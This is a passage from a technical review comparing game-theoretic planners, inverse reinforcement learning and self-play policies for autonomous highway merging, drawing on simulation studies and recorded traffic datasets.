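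In the paper's example, three cars share a lane and the third is catching up with the slower first car. There are two equilibria, because either the first or the third car can change lanes to avoid the conflict. The projection changed each cost by at most 0.125 and the margin was 0.5, so both equilibria remained. F was lowest when the third car changed lanes, as the right-of-way rule requires.

The margin applies to misjudged drivers too. In the 2×2 example, suppose the merging car knows its own payoffs but may be wrong about the mainline driver's. Ahead/yield holds despite errors of up to 5 in each payoff, because the mainline driver would lose 10 by continuing. Behind/continue holds only for errors of up to 1, because that driver would lose 2 by yielding. The merging car's riskier choice has the larger margin, and raising the crash penalty from 10 to 100 increases that margin to 50. The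 margin covers errors about what a driver wants, but not a driver who hasn't seen the merging car and isn't weighing these payoffs at all.

The margin also doesn't show which equilibrium the other driver will follow. The 2×2 example is already a potential game, and F has the same value at both equilibria.

Liu, Tseng and colleagues point out that a short list of clearly different actions usually gives a larger margin than a long list of similar ones. A game should therefore be more reliable at predicting whether a driver will yield than whether they will brake at 2 or 3 metres per second squared.

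When cars broke the traffic rules, Nash games that included all the cars could be more robust than sets of two-car games, according to Kataria and colleagues' summary of a 2024 comparison by Bateman, Xin, Tseng and Liu. *Nash or Stackelberg?* simulated intersection crossings and measured safety, travel efficiency and computing time. A plausible reason for the difference is that a car reacting to a rule-breaker also affects other cars, which a two-car game ignores. The larger game also takes more computing.

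### The price of caution on a ramp

In two-car games, a single neighbour the automated car is unsure about can also hold it back. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that the car plays one game against each neighbour and then takes the most conservative of the resulting decisions. Liu, Tseng and colleagues warn that two-car games can even lead to deadlock.

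A car on a ramp uses up its lane while it waits for a gap. If its monitor requires an 8-metre gap, it may never find one in the dense traffic that Bouton and colleagues simulated, where some gaps were under 2 metres. Stopping at the end of the ramp is also dangerous, because the car then needs a far larger gap than it would have needed while moving. If the mainline traffic travels at 25 metres per second and the merging car accelerates from rest at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 seconds to match that speed, and a mainline car gains 125 metres on it in that time.

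Tian and colleagues answer this objection by making the car cautious only with drivers whose behavior the game fails to explain. This doesn't help with a driver who ignores the merging car, but the merging car shouldn't squeeze in front of that driver anyway.

The merging car can also look for a different driver. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) tested this on small cars at Georgia Tech, with a merge zone about 15 metres long. In each trial, one of the two traffic cars was "friendly", and a person made it drop back only if the merging car tried to enter in front of it. The planner modelled the driver with a standard car-following formula, which didn't match how the person controlled the car. Planners that probed the other cars still merged successfully more often than those that didn't, but they accelerated and steered more.

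Probing fails if no driver yields before the lane runs out. A designer could require the monitor to prevent stops at the end of the ramp as well as collisions. The monitor would then intervene earlier, but against a worst-case driver there may be states in which it can't guarantee that neither happens.

### A misfit is not a forecast

These methods can detect unexpected behavior without changing the game model while the car is driving. The car can recognize that a driver's actions are improbable under every type it knows, but it can't tell whether the driver is distracted, avoiding debris or weighing time and safety differently. It can also fail to notice that a driver fits none of its types, for example when the driver slows down for traffic ahead and so looks like a follower.

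Once the car detects a misfit, it guards against a wider range of actions but can't predict any better which one the driver will take. Suppose drivers at one ramp routinely speed up for a second and then drop back to let a car in. A confidence-aware monitor whose game doesn't include this pattern would widen the range each time, and if the belief resets at every merge, the car would predict the hundredth such driver no better than the first. To predict the pattern, it would need a new type or new payoffs, which have to come from a designer or from data.

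## What training on data adds

Training can serve three purposes in a merging system. A network trained to copy a game's solutions produces them faster than solving the game does. Fitting payoffs to recorded traffic changes what the game predicts other drivers will do. A trained policy, which turns observations directly into actions, can replace the game, although its designer usually still writes the payoffs it learns to maximise.

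### Copying a game's solutions

The neural network in Liu and colleagues' forced-merge controller is trained by imitation learning to reproduce the solutions to games. Without the network, one decision with three mainline cars could require solving thousands of small games, because the controller checks each of its candidate trajectories against both roles of every car at each of four future steps. Solving each game means comparing up to 162 × 81 = 13,122 pairs of trajectories.

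If the training examples come only from situations the exact solution leads to, a small error can take the network into a situation it has no examples of, where it makes a larger error. Liu and colleagues prevented this with Dataset Aggregation. The network makes the decisions in simulation, the game solver works out the correct answer for each resulting situation, and these answers join the training examples for the next round.

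Each decision then took an average of 0.18 to 0.26 seconds on a desktop computer. That is fast enough, because the four steps must cover a 3-second lane change, so each lasts at least 0.75 seconds.

A network that imperfectly copies the game's solutions adds its own errors to those of the game model. Copying also makes the payoffs harder to change, because a designer who adjusts one weight in the payoff formula has to solve the games again and retrain the network.

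### Inferring payoffs from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with payoffs and searches for the behavior that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and searches for the payoffs that best explain it. It needs a rule that links the two, and the usual rule allows for mistakes. If cutting in has payoff U_C and staying in the lane has payoff U_S, the probability of cutting in is

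exp(λU_C) / [exp(λU_C) + exp(λU_S)].

The parameter λ measures how consistently drivers choose the better option, as β does in Tian and colleagues' safety monitor. When both players in a game choose by this rule and each allows for the other's mistakes, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose drivers cut into 27% of 2-second gaps and 73% of 3-second gaps. The log-odds of cutting in are then about −1 and +1. If g is the gap in seconds, a payoff difference of 2g − 5 with λ = 1 fits both figures, and so does a difference of g − 2.5 with λ = 2. The data therefore can't separate how much drivers care about the gap from how consistently they choose.

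*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) applied this method to cut-ins, which are lane changes into gaps so short that the driver behind has to brake. Song used highD, a set of German motorway recordings, and selected situations in which a driver was alongside a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds for at least a second and was travelling at a somewhat different speed from the car behind the gap. A situation counted as a cut-in if the driver changed lanes within the next 3 seconds. Song used about 586,000 samples for fitting and 295,000 for testing, and 21.5% of the samples were cut-ins.

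Song compared four fitted models with a 2022 game by Wang and colleagues. The game's hand-built payoff combines the acceleration predicted by a car-following formula with the braking needed to avoid a crash. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
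| **Always predict "stay"** | 78.5% | – | 0% |
| **Hand-built payoff** | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| **Fitted: basic features** | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| **Fitted: more detailed features** | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| **Fitted: recent history added** | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| **Fitted: simulated forecasts added** | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

Always predicting "stay" is more accurate than any of the models. Song points out that accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is much more common, and emphasises that the best fitted model has 11 times the precision of the hand-built game.

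That ratio can't be right for the test data as Song describes them. Out of every 100 situations, 21.5 are cut-ins, and a recall of 39% means the hand-built game correctly predicts 8.4 of them. Even if it wrongly predicted a cut-in in all the other 78.5, its precision would be 9.6%, not 4.4%. Song also reports that the game correctly identified 74.3% of the "stay" cases, which implies a precision of about 29%. The 5.3% for the model with simulated forecasts is impossible for the same reason. The fitted model with recent history still does better than the hand-built game on both measures, but by a much smaller margin than Song reports.

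The results also provide little evidence about game theory. In the first three fitted models, cutting in has the same payoff whether or not the other driver yields. In the 2×2 example, this would mean giving ahead/yield and ahead/continue the same number instead of 1 and −10. The other driver's reply then has no effect on the calculation, so each model is an ordinary statistical model of one driver's choice.

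Song reads the fitted weights as a guide to what drivers value, but three of the four weights Song discusses are exactly 2.000, the upper limit of the range allowed in fitting (−2 to 2). Those three weights therefore show the direction of a preference but not its strength.

The most useful result for merging is that adding recent history, as half-second averages and trends, raised recall from 24% to 49%, with some loss of precision. A driver's last few movements evidently carry information that a snapshot of positions and speeds doesn't, and online estimation relies on the same assumption.

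A merging car couldn't use these payoffs directly. The drivers in Song's data could always stay in their lane, so the data don't show how drivers behave when their lane is ending. Song also tuned the fitting to catch rare cut-ins, which makes the predicted probabilities too high, so a planner that compares them with a threshold such as 5/6 would first have to correct them. Finally, one set of weights describes the average driver, and Khakpour and colleagues' game predicted trajectories better than a single learned payoff formula did.

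### A policy trained inside a game

When several cars learn at once, each car's best behavior keeps changing because the others are changing too, and training may never settle. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, look for games in which it does settle. Their Markov potential games extend the potential games described earlier from single decisions to whole drives. When one car alone changes its policy, the change in the shared function Φ matches the change in that car's expected total payoff. Each car can then improve its own payoff step by step, which also raises Φ, until the cars reach a Nash equilibrium.

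Yan and Liu give two conditions for such a game. Each car's movement must depend only on its own controls, and its payoff must be the sum of terms that concern only itself, such as speed and comfort, and terms it shares equally with one other car, such as a collision penalty. Φ is then the sum of every car's own terms and all the shared terms, with each shared term counted once.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that when one car changes its policy, every other car drives exactly as before. But the cars in Yan and Liu's simulation choose their accelerations from what they observe, including their distance to their neighbours. If the merging car starts to cut in and the mainline car brakes, the mainline car's loss of comfort lowers Φ but not the merging car's payoff, so the two no longer change by the same amount. The guarantee therefore covers only cars that follow plans fixed in advance.

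In practice, Yan and Liu trained one network for all nine cars in the scene by maximising Φ. This resembles training a team more than finding an equilibrium among rivals. They also wrote the payoffs by hand, including a desired speed of 15 metres per second for every car, so the payoffs still involve guesswork.

They compared this policy with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which only the merging car learned and the others followed a standard car-following formula. Both policies had the same payoffs. The collision figures are averages over five training runs, so they include fractions.

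| Surrounding cars | Trained as a group: collisions | Average speed | Trained alone: collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group-trained policy** | 0 in 500 | 11.0 m/s | 0 in 500 | 12.0 m/s |
| **Car-following formula** | 0 in 500 | 5.7 m/s | 0 in 500 | 9.7 m/s |
| **Constant speed** | 15.4 in 500 | 1.8 m/s | 15.6 in 500 | 2.1 m/s |
| **Recorded traffic** | 0 in 100 | 7.1 m/s | 3.6 in 100 | 6.8 m/s |

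Constant-speed cars are the clearest test of a driver type that neither policy encountered in training. Both policies collided in about 3% of those merges, even though they slowed almost to a standstill on average. Training as a group did not prevent collisions with drivers who don't react.

The recorded merges come from Interstate 80 in California. In these merges, the policy that had trained alone collided in 3.6% of runs. It had no collisions among the kind of car it had trained with, so it had probably adapted too closely to that kind. The group-trained policy had no collisions, kept a larger distance from other cars than the human drivers had, and drove more smoothly but about 10% more slowly. Zero collisions in 100 merges is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. As in Liu and colleagues' test on recorded traffic, the other cars couldn't react.

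In one of these merges, the human driver tried to enter ahead of a car that didn't yield, but had to fall back to the gap behind it. The policy aimed for that gap from the start. Yan and Liu didn't run a game planner on the same merges, so the test doesn't show whether training improved on solving the game directly.

### Learning the order of play

A network can also learn who should lead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, show with a small game why the order matters:

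| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: down** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If player 1 leads, it chooses up, because player 2 would respond to down by choosing right. Both players then get 40. If player 2 leads, it chooses right, because player 1 would respond to left by choosing down, which would leave player 2 with nothing. Both players then get 20.

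In their method, one network picks an order for the current situation every few time steps, and other networks act in that order. It beat four other learning methods on two simulated walking and running bodies. On one of the bodies, it scored 5,176 on average, and the next best method scored 4,502.

The groups of joints in such a body share one reward and one controller, so they can't disagree about the order. In the game above, the players also agree that player 1 should lead. In a merge, each driver would rather lead, and two cars that had learned different orders would again have a role conflict. The method therefore suits connected cars that accept a common order, like the trucks in Hu and colleagues' merge test. It could replace the hand-designed search used there.

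### Self-play and its conventions

In self-play, copies of the policy in training drive the other cars, so those cars improve along with it. Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, used it for a zipper merge, where some cars need to move left and others right within a few hundred metres. A policy trained only among rule-based cars became too specialised to them. Tang then repeatedly added earlier versions of the policy to the traffic, and the rate of successful merges rose from 63% to over 98%. The cars also learned to yield, overtake and use their turn signals.

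Later projects extended self-play to general driving. The best known, Gigaflow (2025), used no human driving data and reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce it on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Their better model trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving. Each simulated car had its own randomly chosen payoff weights, which gave some cars a very strong incentive to avoid collisions and others almost none.

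Sisask and colleagues then set up 63 conflicts in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line would have collided if both had kept their speed. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, against the traffic rules. Hiding the yield lines from the cars changed which car went first in only one case. The cars had settled who went first by a convention of their own, which works only if both cars follow it.

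A driving policy can rely too heavily on other drivers to cooperate. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with rule-based traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was approaching. Both cars braked, and neither did anything to resolve the standoff. Sisask and colleagues list this overreliance as one reason their policies did worse than Gigaflow.

The training also exposed errors in the hand-written payoffs. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane.

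Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use human driving to steer self-play toward human conventions:

1. They train a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then freeze it.
2. They train the policy by self-play with a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.
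3. During self-play, they add a penalty for choosing actions with probabilities that differ from the frozen network's.

The penalty in step 3 is λ Σ τ ln(τ/π), summed over the possible actions, where τ is the frozen network's probability for an action, π is the policy's, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the frozen network yields 90% of the time. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0 if the policy yields 90% of the time, 0.37 if it yields half the time, and 1.76 if it yields only 10% of the time.

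Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for the same self-play without human data. A model that had learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of recorded driving, caused a collision in 1.6%. But the human data also made the policy leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, so the share it completed without either failure barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%.

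Such a small amount of data can change behavior because the policy learns to drive through self-play, and the data only have to influence the choice between conventions that work about equally well. In the 2×2 example, ahead/yield and behind/continue have the same joint payoff, so a small penalty on one of them determines the merging order. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large model of human driving as the reference.

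Research groups disagree about how much human data a policy needs. *TerraZero* (2026) presents policies that were trained without human demonstrations and work in cities and datasets they did not train on. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no demonstrations and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics and rewards. When two conventions would both work, policies trained in either way can learn which one human drivers follow only through the rewards that designers write.

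It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained alongside up to ten copies of itself with one trained only with recorded and rule-based cars. Across six tests, the self-play policy had no consistent advantage, although it trained for twice as many updates. Self-play may have helped so much in Tang's study because the rule-based cars there were simpler than the mix of cars in *DriveZero*.

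Of the recent projects, *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) is the closest to motorway merging. Its policy trained on 22 American highway maps and then drove in 512 scenarios, each with at least one lane change, from a set of German recordings called exiD. It did better than an earlier self-play method on every measure, but the comparison didn't include a game-theoretic planner.

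### Which comparisons exist

None of these studies compares a fixed game, a game with online estimation and a trained policy on the same merges. The closest comparisons each address part of the question.

Bouton and colleagues' trained network collided less often when it also received a running estimate of each driver's cooperativeness. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* compares its game, which estimates driving style, with Nash and Stackelberg planners but not with a trained policy. The five mainline cars in its test all use the same car-following formula with different settings, such as preferred headway, so the test shows how the planner performs with variations on one kind of driver.

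*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) compares a trained policy with other learning methods and a planner that samples possible trajectories, but again not with a game-theoretic model. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of merges in medium traffic and collided less often than the sampling planner at every traffic density tested. It also merged faster than a human-driven car.

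Tests against unfamiliar drivers are rarer still, and all of those above use simulated or replayed cars. Policies failed among Yan and Liu's constant-speed cars and Sisask and colleagues' rule-based traffic in ways they hadn't among copies of themselves. Self-play results are therefore a poor guide to how a policy will handle other drivers.

The tests on recorded merges are also too small to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues' controller had one collision in 198 merges, and Yan and Liu's policy had none in 100. A study would need roughly 4,700 merges per method to have an 80% chance of telling a collision rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. It would also have to test the methods on the same merges, with drivers who react to the autonomous vehicle.

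Tang worked at Apple, one of Liu's co-authors at Ford, and one of Cornelisse's at Valeo, a French car parts supplier. All three papers describe research in simulation rather than a system that carries passengers. Tang describes the typical approach to merging as a two-stage process in which the software looks for a large enough gap and then calculates a path into it. Tang writes that this works in most situations but becomes hard to manage when, for example, several cars try to move into the same lane at once.

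### The case for training and the case against

The main argument for training is that hand-written payoffs are guesses. Song's comparison supports this, even after correcting the precision figure, because features fitted to data predicted cut-ins better than a physics-based formula. A designer also can't list every kind of driver in advance. Randomising payoffs, as Sisask and colleagues do, exposes a policy to a continuous range of drivers instead of two or three types. In their simulation, nearly half of all collisions involved a car with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, so careful cars had plenty of training with careless ones.

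But training can only use situations that occur in the data or the simulator. Liu and colleagues note that public traffic recordings contain too few interactions between several vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues had too few close conflicts in their data to show how strongly drivers avoid them.

Safety is the main argument against learning. Liu and colleagues object that reinforcement learning usually promotes safety through the reward instead of enforcing it as a hard limit. In Tang's reward function, for example, a successful merge is worth 100 and a collision −500. If giving up the merge earns 0, going ahead is better whenever 100(1 − p) − 500p is positive, where p is the probability of a collision. Leaving aside the smaller terms in the reward, a policy that maximizes expected reward would accept any collision risk below 1 in 6. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't impose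 a hard limit.

A designer can add a separate safety check, as Tian and colleagues did for a game planner. Yan and Liu allow a mainline car only accelerations that keep its time to collision with the cars directly ahead and behind above 3 seconds, but their merging car still collided with constant-speed cars. A stricter check would need its own assumptions about what the other driver might do, so the designer would again have to decide which drivers to guard against.

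Trained policies are also hard to interpret, as Lin and Tian point out. When Liu and colleagues' controller does not merge, an engineer can look up the probability it assigned to the other driver being a leader and the risk it calculated. A policy's network contains hundreds of thousands of weights, none of which represents a role. Sisask and colleagues had to watch recordings of 110 red-light violations to find out why their policy ran the lights.

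Finally, a trained policy doesn't change during the drive, so what it can adapt to depends on its inputs. Yan and Liu's network receives only the current positions and speeds of nearby cars. It responds with the same acceleration to a mainline driver who has just eased off and one who has just sped up, if both are now at the same distance and speed. It reacts to changes in the situation, as a replanning game does, but it can't take a driver's earlier behavior into account. Sisask and colleagues' better model has the same limit.

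A network with memory could learn to tell drivers who yield from drivers who don't by their first movements if its training traffic includes both, because doing so increases its reward. It would then be estimating each driver's behavior online without explicit types or probabilities, and its estimates would be reliable only for the kinds of drivers in its training traffic.

Retraining can extend that range. For the ramp where drivers speed up before letting a car in, engineers can add recordings to the training data and release a new version. The policy handles such drivers better only after the update. Changing the weights while the car drives would remove the delay, but the car would then run a different policy from the one engineers tested for safety before release.
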